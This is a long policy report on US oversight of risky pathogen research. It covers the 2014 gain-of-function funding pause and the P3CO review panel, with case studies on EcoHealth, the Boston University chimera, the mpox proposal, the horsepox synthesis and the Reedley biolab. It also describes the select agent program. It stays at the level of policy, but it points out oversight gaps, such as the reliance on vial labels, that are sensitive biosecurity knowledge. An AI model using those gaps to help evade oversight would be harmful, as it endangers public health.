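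Deliberate acts were harder to quantify. If someone inside a laboratory stole a virus stock or an infected animal and secretly infected a member of the public, the victim would not get the health monitoring and isolation that laboratory workers do, so an outbreak would be much more likely. Gryphon calculated that such an event would have to happen only once every 50 to 200 years to match the entire risk from accidents. It also assessed the misuse of published results and found little flu information left to protect, because journals had already published methods for all the worrying traits. For coronaviruses, a significant risk of misuse remained.

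The assessment also found that making coronaviruses more virulent in animals was critical for building models of human disease, and that selecting viruses resistant to new drugs was critical for getting those drugs approved. Casagrande said safer methods would also work for some other purposes.

### Why the numbers were only relative

NIH had asked for an absolute measure of the risk of an accident, but Gryphon could not supply one. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (Ritterson and Casagrande, 2017) attributes this to a lack of data. Human error dominated the risk. In one set of scenarios, a worker was roughly 30 times more likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm than the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet the analysts found only one source of error rates measured directly in biological laboratories, and they borrowed the rest from other industries, mainly aerospace and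 nuclear power. The country also had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents to check the model against.

A ratio cannot tell a funder whether a project is safe enough. Take the tenfold difference between seasonal and pandemic flu in the table. If a laboratory working on seasonal flu had one infection every 10 years, the ratio would imply one every 100 years for pandemic flu. If the seasonal figure were one in 1,000 years, the pandemic figure would be one in 10,000. The ratio is the same in both cases, and a cautious official might refuse the first project and approve the second. (These figures are illustrations, not estimates.)

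Casagrande told the board that nobody could work out from results in ferrets how fast a strain would spread in a human city, and that nobody knew whether the enhanced strains already made in ferrets were in the dangerous range.

Outside experts had little time to check Gryphon Scientific's report. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Lynn Klotz (2015) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation complained that he had less than a month before the deadline for comments, so he confined himself to the chapter on accidents. Fouchier had predicted in December 2014 that whatever numbers came out, "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere." He was right. Ritterson and Casagrande write that without absolute figures, the acceptable level of risk remained unresolved, and that this distracted from the policy questions.

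### From the board's advice to a federal procedure

On May 24, 2016, the NSABB voted unanimously for its final report, which concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. That subset was work that could reasonably be expected to produce a pathogen that was highly virulent, highly transmissible, and likely to spread widely and uncontrollably. This was close to the one combination that Gryphon had singled out, though Casagrande told the meeting that the draft did not fit well with his findings on viruses that evade immunity.

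The board found existing oversight insufficient for such work. It recommended that a panel above the funding agency review each proposal against eight principles before any money was committed. The principles included that the pathogen could arise naturally, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the potential benefits justified the risks. The board also said that some studies should not go ahead at all, but it declined to list them.

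Three other recommendations would have changed the system more:

- The government should consider ways to oversee this research "regardless of funding source," including work by American companies abroad.
- It should consider a system for collecting data on laboratory accidents and near misses.
- An independent advisory body should help to evaluate how the policy worked in practice.

Gerald Epstein, who was coordinating the policy for the White House, reminded members that their report was advisory and that some recommendations would be easier to turn into policy than others.

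OSTP published its guidance on January 9, 2017, eleven days before President Obama left office. The guidance adopted the board's advice on review before funding, which was the easiest part to carry out because it required no new law. It left out the accident database, and Ritterson and Casagrande feared that momentum for the database would be lost. The reviews also did not cover privately funded work, because they concerned federal funding decisions.

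The health department took another eleven months to adopt its own procedure, the P3CO framework. NIH lifted the pause the same day, December 19, 2017, after 38 months.

The framework covered different research from the pause. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) applied it to any kind of pathogen, whereas the pause had named three kinds of virus. But the framework required that the pathogen be likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, whereas the pause had required an increase in only one of these traits in mammals. Some experiments that the government had stopped in 2014 could therefore restart in 2018 without the new review.

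### The argument over lifting it

In his statement for NIH (2017), Collins gave two reasons for lifting the pause: the research helped the country prepare for rapidly evolving pathogens, and the framework now provided a thorough review. He played down the change to reporters, calling the policy "just a way of regularizing the process," according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*.

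Samuel Stanley, who chaired the NSABB, argued that evolution would produce enhanced flu strains whatever scientists did, and that research could help people recognize and counter them. The bird flu H7N9, for example, had by then infected more than 1,500 people and killed about 40 percent of them, but it did not spread easily between humans, WNYC's *NIH Lifts Ban On Research That Could Make Deadly Viruses Even Worse* (2017) reported. Virologists wanted to know which mutations might let it do so.

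In May 2016, Stanley also said the pause had created uncertainty well beyond the affected projects and might have put young scientists off the field. Fouchier, whose bird flu proposals had won approval before the pause and then stalled, hoped to resubmit them. Kawaoka planned to propose experiments he could not do during the pause.

Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" because it set up a formal review, but he thought any such review should reject these experiments, which in his view had done almost nothing to prepare anyone for a pandemic. He also saw a flaw in requiring applicants to show that there is no safer way to answer their question. If the question is whether a particular natural strain could easily evolve to spread between ferrets, only the dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty. He told CIDRAP in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*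 that the applicant would always pass, and that the answer would be of little use because every strain in nature is different.

This objection is hard to answer because it follows from how the rule works and doesn't depend on an estimate of the risk. A reviewer could still reject such a proposal by finding that the knowledge was not worth the danger. But Richard Ebright of Rutgers pointed out that the framework did not explicitly require benefits to outweigh risks. Reviewers had to decide only whether the risks were "justified" in comparison with the benefits, which gave them a lot of discretion.

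Some critics objected to parts of the policy without wanting a ban. Inglesby praised the review above the funding agency but wanted to see it working before the pause ended. He also objected to the exemption for surveillance work, since an experiment's purpose does not change how dangerous a new strain is. Michael Osterholm, the former NSABB member, thought scientists could do the work safely but worried that nobody had settled how they should publish it, the problem the board had faced in 2012.

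### What had changed by December 2017

The government lifted the pause in 2017 because it had met the condition it set in 2014, which was to adopt a new policy on gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* noted this condition at the time. The 2014 announcement did not specify how strict the policy had to be or what it had to achieve.

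Nobody had shown that the risk had fallen. There was no absolute estimate for 2014 to compare with one for 2017, still no national record of accidents, and no count of high-containment laboratories. The CDC had tightened its own procedures, which may well have made its laboratories safer, but the pause did not depend on that, and most of the affected research took place elsewhere.

Officials paused funding in 2014 to work out which studies should go forward and under what conditions, and they had never promised to lower the risk of accidents. A review that turned down the worst proposals would reduce the danger even if laboratories were no safer than before. In December 2017 nobody yet knew whether the new review would do this, and its panel saw very few projects in the years that followed. The experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 review were still evenly split over the benefits.

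### What a pause needs if its end is to mean something

The first requirement is a scope that people can apply to their own work. NIH exempted almost half of the projects covered by the 2014 definition, which had looked precise, and scientists whose work it may not have covered stopped anyway. Publishing worked examples of research inside and outside the scope, and naming someone to answer questions within days, would have taken little effort.

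Someone also has to be responsible for ending a pause. The 2014 terms allowed the head of the funding agency to grant exceptions but did not require anyone to end the pause. The NSABB, the National Academies, the White House and the health department were all involved, and when the one-year target passed, no single official had to account for the delay. Letting the pause continue by default was cautious, but the burden fell on the researchers with stalled projects rather than the officials who were late.

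The conditions for ending a pause matter most, and officials should write them before they know how the deliberation will turn out. "Adopt a policy" is a poor condition because any policy would satisfy it. Better conditions would have been a working system for reporting accidents and near misses, a stated level of acceptable risk, or a first round of reviews with published results, which is roughly what Inglesby wanted. An outsider could have checked each of these. Meeting them would have taken time, possibly years for the accident data, so they make sense only for a pause narrow enough to let safer work continue. NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research again in June 2025, and that suspension was also to last until a new White House policy took effect.

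## Why the federal review panel saw so few projects, 2017 to 2024

The P3CO framework, which replaced the funding pause in December 2017, set up a panel in the health department to review the riskiest pathogen research before an agency paid for it. By the end of 2024 the panel had reviewed four projects, two of them left over from the pause.

The panel may have seen so few projects because very few proposals were dangerous enough to qualify, or because it saw only what the funding agencies chose to send. Nobody has published the evidence needed to tell which explanation is right. But the procedure and three disputes over projects that never reached the panel show how a dangerous project could have gone unreviewed without the panel knowing.

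### How a project reached the panel

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) sets out the procedure, which had five steps:

1. The funding agency put a proposal through ordinary peer review for scientific merit.
2. If the agency was still considering the proposal, it made the coverage decision: was the work "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use" an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen?
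3. If so, the agency had to refer the proposal to the departmental panel, with an analysis of its risks and benefits.
4. The panel judged the proposal against eight criteria and recommended funding it, refusing it or funding it with changes.
5. The agency made the final decision, wrote any safety conditions into the grant, and reported what it had decided to the department and OSTP.

The eight criteria resembled the NSABB's 2016 principles. Besides the risks, benefits and safer alternatives, the panel considered whether the science was sound and whether the laboratory could handle an accident. The panel would recommend against any proposal that did not meet all eight, but its advice did not bind the funding agency. Department officials told GAO that the National Security Council had decided that only a funding agency could award money or attach conditions to it (*Public Health Preparedness*,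 2023).

In practice, NIAID, which funds most of this work, handled the second step. A program officer there looked for proposals that might qualify, and a committee of the institute's own program staff and leaders decided which to refer. NIAID told its staff to "err on the side of inclusion."

Agencies applied a narrow definition that covered only pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. It excluded natural pathogens, however dangerous, and pathogens that scientists had altered during surveillance or vaccine development. The framework also listed the seven effects from the 2012 DURC policy, such as helping a pathogen resist treatment. These were reasons for the panel to take extra care with a proposal it had already received, but they did not oblige an agency to refer a proposal to the panel.

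The framework did not specify how probable an outcome had to be before someone could "reasonably" anticipate it. An expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Under either reading, an experiment with a one in five chance of producing a pandemic virus would go ahead without the panel's review, although many people would want a risk that high to be reviewed.

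### The four referrals

The department's preparedness office, ASPR, coordinated the panel. Its current account, ASPR's *Research Reviews*, gives these outcomes:

| Year referred | Research | Panel's advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne transmission of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
| 2018 | Transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | Acceptable with changes | NIAID released the money in 2019 |
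| 2019 | Part of a program of flu research centers | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded only the other work |
| 2024 | Not published | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIAID funded none of it |

NIAID had first funded the two 2018 projects in 2013, before the pause interrupted them. So it referred only two new proposals under the framework, five years apart. Neither got money for its enhanced-pathogen work, which suggests the panel was willing to object to the projects it reviewed.

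The public record of the 2019 case is inconsistent, however. In an earlier version of its tally, published when there had been only three reviews, HHS wrote that the panel had found some of the enhanced-pathogen work acceptable with extra safeguards, and that NIAID then chose to spend the money on safer methods. GAO was told the same in 2022. The earlier and later versions might describe the same recommendation with different emphasis, but they differ on whether the panel or the funder stopped the work. Outsiders cannot check because HHS did not publish the recommendation.

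The department published descriptions of the projects that NIAID funded, but withheld proposals that it turned down. It did not name the reviewers or explain how they applied the criteria. There was also no public list of the proposals that NIAID considered referring but did not refer. The three disputes below became public through progress reports and audits, a scientific paper, and a magazine interview.

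### The EcoHealth grant

EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, won a grant from NIAID in May 2014 to study the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. It passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. Researchers there built *chimeras*, viruses that combine genetic material from different viruses, by attaching the spike proteins of various bat coronaviruses to another natural bat virus.

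NIAID decided at least twice whether federal oversight policy covered its grant to EcoHealth Alliance. The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) describes both decisions. In May 2016, after reading a progress report, NIAID staff wrote to EcoHealth that the work might fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth replied that its chimeras were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIAID if any of them grew much faster than expected. NIAID accepted this in July 2016 and decided that the pause did not apply. Two years later, it reviewed the grant under the new framework and decided that the framework did not apply either.

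NIH officials gave GAO two reasons for not sending the bat virus experiments to the panel. They said the viruses were not potential pandemic pathogens because they had not been shown to infect humans, and that NIH did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. The second reason addresses the framework's criterion. The first is weaker, because the definition covered a dangerous pathogen "resulting from" an enhancement, even if the starting virus was not dangerous. NIAID's procedure began with proposals that involved a potential pandemic pathogen, so NIAID could exclude a project early because its starting virus looked harmless.

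NIAID treated the work as carrying some risk. From 2018, the grant required EcoHealth to notify the institute immediately if a chimera grew more than ten times as much as the natural strain. Further work might then need the panel's review. The decision on whether the work needed review therefore depended on results from a laboratory in China and on EcoHealth reporting them.

The arrangement failed. EcoHealth's report on the fifth year of the grant was due in September 2019, but NIH did not ask for it until July 2021 and received it that August. NIH concluded from the report that a virus had passed the growth limit and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth argued that NIH had misread the experiment, that its previous annual report had already described it, and that NIH's online system had locked EcoHealth out when it tried to submit the fifth-year report. The auditors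 found a draft from July 2019 but no sign that EcoHealth had submitted it or told NIH about a technical problem. They also faulted NIH for never explaining what "immediate" notification meant. EcoHealth could not get the scientific records from Wuhan that might have settled what happened.

On April 30, 2020, NIAID staff noticed a reference to possible enhanced pathogens in the application for a second EcoHealth grant. They asked EcoHealth for details and decided a week later that the research did not qualify. They did not send it to NIAID's referral committee, despite the instruction to err on the side of inclusion, but they added a requirement to stop work if certain results appeared.

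The inspector general concluded that NIH had "missed opportunities" to monitor the research. The auditors did not judge whether NIAID's coverage decisions were scientifically correct, which they considered beyond their expertise. They recommended, among other things, that NIH define what counts as immediate notification and check whether NIAID staff were following the policy on inclusion. NIH agreed with both recommendations. It promised a definition within 90 days of the audit and pointed to an NSABB working group that was already assessing the review process.

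Politicians have argued about whether the grant paid for gain-of-function research. The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee reported that Lawrence Tabak, NIH's deputy director, had acknowledged that it did. Tabak was using the term in its generic sense, which covers far more research than the panel was meant to review. Committee Democrats instead emphasized in a staff report that they had found no evidence that work under the grant led to the creation of the virus that causes COVID-19.

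The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe the experiments in the late report or the previous one were associated with the pandemic virus. Whatever the origin, NIAID alone decided that the panel did not need to review the grant, then went almost two years without the late report, which might have led it to reverse that decision.

### The Boston University chimera

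In October 2022, scientists at Boston University posted a study of a chimeric virus they had made by adding the Omicron variant's spike protein to an early strain of SARS-CoV-2. The chimeric virus killed 80 percent of infected mice, compared with 100 percent for the early strain and none for Omicron.

Whether this was an enhancement depends on which parent strain you compare the chimera with. The university compared it with the early strain and argued that the experiment had made the virus less dangerous. Critics compared it with Omicron, the strain then in circulation.

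The paper credited NIH grants, but an NIAID official told the news outlet STAT that the researchers had not cleared this experiment with the institute. The university responded that it had paid for the experiments itself and that the NIH money had supported only tools and equipment. By that account, it had no duty to report the experiments. Its biosafety committee and the city's public health agency had approved the work.

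Whom the researchers should have told depends on which account of the funding is right. If the NIH grants supported the experiment, they should have raised it with their program officer at NIAID, who could have sent it to the institute's referral committee. They might have had to do this partway through the grant, because a review of proposals cannot catch an experiment that the proposal did not describe. If the university alone paid, the P3CO framework did not apply and the researchers had nobody at the department to tell. Either way, the university made the first decision about whether the framework covered the experiment when it concluded that it did not need to ask.

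The select agent laws did not help either, because the CDC had not listed SARS-CoV-2. It had left the virus off the list because hospitals and testing laboratories would otherwise have had to report each time they identified it in a patient's sample, and only registered laboratories could have worked on treatments. The law let the department exempt people from these rules in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days.

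The CDC found a partial solution after an official at a research institution volunteered, in April 2021, that scientists there were planning an experiment that could enhance SARS-CoV-2. The CDC based its rule on that experiment, and in November it listed chimeras that combined SARS-CoV-2 with the original SARS virus. Regulators could restrict these chimeras without disrupting the pandemic response. But the Boston scientists had combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2, so the rule did not cover their chimera, as GAO confirmed.

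### The mpox proposal

In the third case, Bernard Moss, a scientist at NIAID, told *Science* in 2022 that he planned to put genes from a more lethal version of the mpox virus into a less deadly one to learn what made the first so severe. Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee asked NIH whether anyone had reviewed the plan under the P3CO framework. They thought the experiment clearly might create an enhanced pathogen, and they noted that the review panel appeared to have been inactive since 2019 (*E&C Republicans Question NIH Over Experiment Using More Lethal Monkeypox Virus*).

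Health officials answered that no one had "formally proposed" or planned the experiment. But an NIH biosafety committee had approved it on June 30, 2015, according to minutes cited in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Republicans Press HHS and NIH over Withheld Documents* (2024). The House committee accused the officials of misleading it for nearly a year and a half.

HHS maintained that nobody had ever conducted the experiment. The Hill's *House GOP says health officials misled investigation of mpox research* quotes a spokesperson as saying, "The committee is looking for an issue where there isn't one." Committee staff replied that they had seen no documents supporting the department's claim. They also alleged that NIH withdrew its approval only after the committee started asking questions.

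The biosafety committee gave its approval in 2015, before the P3CO framework existed, so the approval was not a P3CO coverage decision. The funding pause was in force at the time, but it covered only flu, SARS and MERS, and mpox was not on the DURC list. The framework later applied to proposed research that an agency was considering for funding, including work by the government's own scientists. An experiment that already had approval did not fit easily into that procedure. NIH did not require its internal review committee to check its own scientists' proposals for enhanced pandemic pathogens until September 2022, almost five years after the framework took effect.

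The panel might not have had jurisdiction anyway. Committee staff estimated that the altered virus might kill 10 to 15 percent of those infected. Yet the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans accuse HHS of lying about lethal mpox project* reported that the work would have fallen outside the regulatory definition because mpox did not count as a pathogen with pandemic potential. That reading has the same weakness as NIH's first reason in the EcoHealth case, because it is based on the virus the scientists started with, not the altered one. U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group critical of the research, gives another possible reason in *Fauci's institute hid mpox gain-of-function plans from Congress and the media*. It says the expected virus would have had high transmissibility but only "moderate" mortality, which would not have met the framework's definition.

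The officials' answers are troubling even if, as HHS says, the experiment never took place and so endangered nobody. Congress had asked only whether a project existed and who had reviewed it, and it took more than a year and the threat of a subpoena to establish that NIH had approved it.

### What GAO concluded in 2023

In its 2020 pandemic relief law, Congress had ordered GAO to examine this oversight. GAO measured the framework against five tests it also uses for nuclear safety: whether the overseer can perform reviews, is open about them, has enough expertise, is independent enough, and has enough power to enforce its decisions.

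The framework fell short on the first two. The panel could not be sure of reviewing everything it should, because agencies had no standard for "reasonably anticipated." HHS and CDC officials conceded that the phrase was open to interpretation and more clarity would help. NIH officials told GAO that the criteria were already well defined, but GAO pointed out that NIAID had found it necessary to write its own guidance.

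GAO also could not assess the panel members' expertise because their identities were secret. The panel's chair said anonymity protected the reviewers, and officials said staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted that names might need protection but thought the department could publish the reviewers' qualifications and explain how they applied the criteria. NIH already publishes how it selects its ordinary peer reviewers.

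GAO was less critical of enforcement and independence. It checked the two projects that NIAID had funded after review and found that the grant conditions matched the panel's advice. It also described the internal committees that decided on referrals, but did not list them as a shortcoming. That was generous, because White House guidance had suggested that reviewers should not report to the head of the office proposing to fund the work. The departmental panel met that standard, but NIAID's referral committee, made up of the institute's own staff, did not.

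HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with GAO's recommendations to define "reasonably anticipated" and publish more about the reviews. It said the NSABB's work would inform its next steps. Both recommendations were still open in March 2025, according to GAO. HHS did agree to a third recommendation, on the 60-day limit for emergency exemptions from the select agent rules. In June 2023, the CDC asked for more flexible authority to exempt an agent during an outbreak.

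### The funder as gatekeeper

All three disputes are about decisions made before the panel could become involved. In the EcoHealth case, and for almost every other project the panel might have reviewed, an institute whose job was to fund infectious disease research made the decision.

NIAID asked whether a proposal needed outside review only after peer reviewers had found it scientifically worthwhile and the institute was considering funding it. Referral meant extra paperwork and delay, and the panel could advise against a project that NIAID wanted. When there was a plausible argument that a project fell outside a vague phrase, even staff acting in good faith had more reasons to accept the argument than to question it.

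Unnecessary referrals were also much easier to detect than projects NIAID wrongly kept back. The panel could say that a referral was unnecessary, but it would not find out about a project it was never sent. Neither would the public, unless a scientist published the results or talked to a reporter.

There are serious arguments for leaving the decision with the funder. NIAID's staff understand these viruses and know the laboratories, and a less knowledgeable panel might waste months on harmless work. The exemptions from the 2014 pause had already shown the drawbacks of a broad definition. NIAID staff also questioned the EcoHealth grant on their own initiative in 2016, before any auditor or politician took an interest.

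Another possible explanation for the four referrals is that the rule was narrow and hardly any projects qualified. The NSABB's 2016 report had suggested that few would, and even the pause halted just 21 projects. CDC officials said they had received no requests to fund work on enhanced pandemic pathogens, and the FDA had not funded any. Some scientists had probably also learned to avoid proposing such work.

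Neither GAO nor the inspector general checked whether the proposals that NIAID did not send to the panel should have gone there, so neither identified a project that clearly belonged before the panel. An independent reviewer could have applied the definition again to a sample of those proposals to find out whether NIAID was being careful or lenient. This would have required little new authority.

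The funder's expertise is a good reason to ask for its opinion, but a weaker reason to let it alone decide whether anyone else reviews a project. The departmental panel already had to include the funding agency's perspective, so it would still have had NIAID's knowledge if someone else had made the coverage decision. In the EcoHealth case, NIAID was also unsure enough to write a condition for what should happen if a virus grew too well. Referring the project to the panel at that point would have taken some time, and the panel might well have agreed with NIAID.

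### Changing the definition or the decider

The government asked the NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate the P3CO framework and the DURC policies, according to the NSABB's 2023 report. The board concluded that the definition was too narrow. Its draft, published in January 2023, warned that "overemphasis" on pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent could lead officials to overlook other dangerous research. The board wanted the definition to include pathogens that were at least moderately transmissible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. It also called for an end to the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work, which Thomas Inglesby had objected to in 2017.

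The wider definition would have made it harder to exclude research on a virus like SARS-CoV-2, which spreads very easily but kills a small share of the people it infects. HHS cited the board's work in its reply to GAO but did not commit to the change. The government responded more fully in May 2024, when the White House issued a single policy to replace both sets of rules.

House Republicans wanted to take final review and approval away from NIH. In June 2024, Energy and Commerce Committee staff proposed giving it to a "wholly independent" body that would publish reports of its decisions, according to ASCP's *House Republicans Pushing To Crack Down On “Gain-Of-Function” Research By NIH* (2024). This would have addressed the conflict of interest in the final funding decision, which a broader definition does not address.

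When the panel approved two flu projects, NIAID followed its advice on both, and it funded none of the work the panel rejected. The panel's main difficulty came before review, in learning which projects existed. Even an independent body with the power to refuse projects would have depended on the funder or the scientists to tell it about them.

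## Privately funded biology and the laws that reach it

The P3CO panel could examine only research that a federal agency was considering funding. A company that pays for its own experiments usually does not have to tell any federal official about them. This gap mattered in two cases, one involving a university scientist working openly for a drug company and the other a fugitive with a warehouse full of unlabeled vials.

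### The horsepox synthesis

In March 2017, the American company Tonix Pharmaceuticals announced that David Evans, a virologist at the University of Alberta in Canada, had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Evans did the work with his colleague Ryan Noyce, and Tonix paid for it. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox that scientists believed was extinct. Tonix wanted to use it in a safer smallpox vaccine.

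Horsepox is not known to cause serious illness in people. Biosecurity experts worried mainly about smallpox, which the world eradicated in the 1970s and against which most younger people have no vaccination. "If it's possible with horsepox, it's possible with smallpox," said the German virologist Gerd Sutter, whom the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists later quoted. *The De Novo Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2017) warned that the work had brought the return of smallpox a step closer. The two scientists, Noyce and Evans, did not deny the technical point. They wrote in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* that probably no virus was now beyond the reach of synthetic biology. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall were calmer in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*. They thought such experiments would stay technically hard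 even after publication, which would rule out some of the people who might want to misuse them.

The authorities found out because the researchers told them. In 2016 the team informed the World Health Organization's advisory committee on smallpox virus research that it had made the virus, according to Berger's *Policy Case Study Synthesis of Horsepox Virus* (2024). As with the bird flu papers, the only decision left was whether to publish, and *PLOS ONE* published the work in January 2018.

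Canada's rules on dual-use research applied to Evans's experiment. They cover research whoever pays for it, but the institution doing the work has to assess the risk and plan how to reduce it, according to ContagionLive's *Mail-Ordering Your Way to Horsepox*. Evans discussed the scope of his project with Canadian authorities. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense expert at George Mason University, thought the experiment should not have gone ahead and said that, as far as he understood, nobody had systematically reviewed the wider implications of making such a virus. If he is right about the review, Canada's rules failed, even though they covered privately funded work, because they left the judgment to the scientist's employer.

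No US review applied to the re-creation of horsepox, because Tonix funded the work, the laboratory was abroad, and horsepox was not a select agent. Even with a federal grant, the experiment might have fallen outside both the DURC policies and the funding pause then in force. The policies covered the re-creation of an extinct agent only if it was one of their 15 listed agents, and the pause covered only flu, SARS and MERS.

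DiEuliis and colleagues pointed out that a successful horsepox vaccine could benefit from federal incentives that offer priority review by the Food and Drug Administration to companies that develop defenses against biological threats. The government could therefore have rewarded Tonix for the results of research that the government had no right to review beforehand.

A law covering only laboratories on American soil would not have helped. Thomas Inglesby warned in *Scientists bring back extinct horsepox virus in lab, raising important biosecurity questions* (2017) that one country may approve work that another has rejected as too risky. A law could instead bind the American sponsor, and the NSABB had suggested in 2016 that the government consider overseeing American companies' work abroad. Tonix later announced that it had synthesized a second poxvirus, vaccinia, and the Bulletin of the Atomic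 Scientists noted that this caused little alarm. Vaccinia was less worrying because laboratories around the world already had it for use in smallpox vaccines.

### The Reedley laboratory

In December 2022 Jesalyn Harper, a code enforcement officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose sticking out of a supposedly vacant warehouse. Inside she found laboratory equipment, medical freezers, about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials. Some labels named pathogens such as HIV. Others were in Mandarin or in code, and many vials had no label.

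*Investigation Into the Reedley Biolab*, a bipartisan report by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, is the fullest account of what happened next. Jia Bei Zhu, a Chinese citizen living under the name David He, ran the laboratory. Canada wanted him for contempt of court in a case over stolen intellectual property. His companies sold fraudulent medical test kits, but investigators never established why he also kept pathogens and mice.

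Harper reported the warehouse to the county and the FBI. About two months later, according to local officials, the FBI told her it had closed its investigation because it believed the property held no weapons of mass destruction. In March 2023 the city obtained a warrant, inspected the building and started asking the CDC for help. Local officials told the committee that the CDC refused to speak with them and hung up on them several times. The CDC came in May, after the local congressman, Jim Costa, intervened.

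CDC staff spent two days there and listed at least 20 potentially infectious agents, including those that cause tuberculosis, dengue and malaria. They relied entirely on the labels and tested no vials, even when local officials offered to pay. The CDC explained in an email that most of the material it could identify was not a select agent, and so was outside its authority, and did not pose a serious threat to public health. In its written findings, the agency reported "no evidence of select agents or toxins."

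In July, local officials and contractors clearing the building under a court order found a freezer labeled "Ebola" with sealed bags inside. Ebola is a select agent. An official emailed the CDC that afternoon to ask whether each container needed its own label to count as a select agent. The CDC replied the next morning that it would typically look for a label on the vial, but the officials had already destroyed the contents. No photograph survives, and the freezer's contents can no longer be identified.

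The CDC disputes much of this. One of its officials told Newsweek that the agency had responded to local requests, and that the committee was wrong to imply the CDC could investigate or seize samples on its own. A committee spokesperson replied that the city's request and a court order had given the CDC all the authority it needed.

The CDC may well have had no power to enter an unregistered warehouse uninvited, but its reason for not testing vials once it was inside is much weaker. According to local officials, a CDC official told them it would be illegal to test a sample that was not labeled with the name of a select agent. The city manager asked whether a terrorist could then avoid the CDC by removing the label from a deadly virus, and the official agreed that this was a gap. The committee found no law that forbade such tests, and it noted that the CDC had tested unlabeled powder during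 the anthrax attacks of 2001.

Federal agents arrested Zhu in October 2023 on charges of distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA. Prosecutors later added conspiracy and wire fraud, but he did not face trial for keeping pathogens. He was found guilty on 12 counts, and the court has set his sentencing for December 14, 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026). His lawyers have asked for a new trial. The committee found evidence that his companies had imported infectious material without a CDC permit, which is illegal for anyone, but the CDC had thought the evidence insufficient.

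The city and county paid $350,000 to dispose of the laboratory's contents and spent years fighting a $30 million lawsuit over the destroyed material, according to the Fresno Bee's *A biolab was found in Vegas* (2026). The city of Fresno and Fresno County have since passed their own ordinances on private laboratories.

On January 31, 2026, police in Las Vegas searched a house linked to Zhu after a tip about another laboratory, Newsday (2026) reported. According to a briefing by the Nevada Office of Emergency Management, items had been moved there from California. Zhu had been in custody since 2023, and his lawyer denied that he was involved. Investigators collected more than 1,000 samples, but many had degraded too much for the FBI to identify, according to *Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026).

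The committee also criticized how easily Zhu's companies had obtained pathogens. The companies bought some from established American laboratories. Federal law required those suppliers to check a buyer's identity only for select agents, whereas anyone buying cold medicine with pseudoephedrine, an ingredient of methamphetamine, has to show photo identification.

### How the select agent program works

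Federal biosafety rules generally depend on federal funding, and the select agent program is the main exception. No other federal biosafety law has enforceable penalties that apply as broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes that even this program covers only certain agents and toxins.

The legal basis of the Federal Select Agent Program is a series of statutes. The Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 regulated transfers of listed agents between laboratories. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred certain people from possessing listed agents. The barred groups include fugitives, people with serious criminal convictions, and foreign nationals, other than US permanent residents, from countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and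 Response Act of 2002 required anyone who holds a listed agent to register, with exemptions for cases such as a hospital that identifies one in a patient's sample and promptly destroys it or hands it over.

Registration works much like a license. The laboratory names an official responsible for compliance and tells the government which agents it will hold, where it will keep them, what work it will do with them and who will handle them. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. Inspectors can visit before the government grants registration and return unannounced. The laboratory must renew its registration at least every three years, keep records of its stocks and immediately report any theft, loss or release.

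A drug company with no federal grant has the same duties as a public university. Anyone who knowingly holds a listed agent without registering faces up to five years in prison, or up to ten if they belong to one of the barred groups.

These are real powers, but they seldom extend to the purpose of the research. A registered laboratory needs prior approval for only a few types of experiment, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors depend on. For most other work, no federal official has to decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk. If the starting organism is not on the list, a laboratory can often alter it without notifying the program, as happened with the Boston University chimera.

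The program also relies on laboratories to register themselves. Its inspectors visit those that have registered or applied to register, and they have no routine way of searching for others. In Reedley, this weakness combined with the CDC's reliance on labels. Zhu would have struggled to pass an FBI check, but he never registered, so nobody checked him.

Congress has sometimes regulated specific acts instead of relying on the select agent list. A 2004 law makes it a crime to synthesize smallpox virus without the health secretary's authority, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. A broader statute forbids possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies. Both laws apply to private individuals, but neither provides for advance review of ordinary experiments.

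### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

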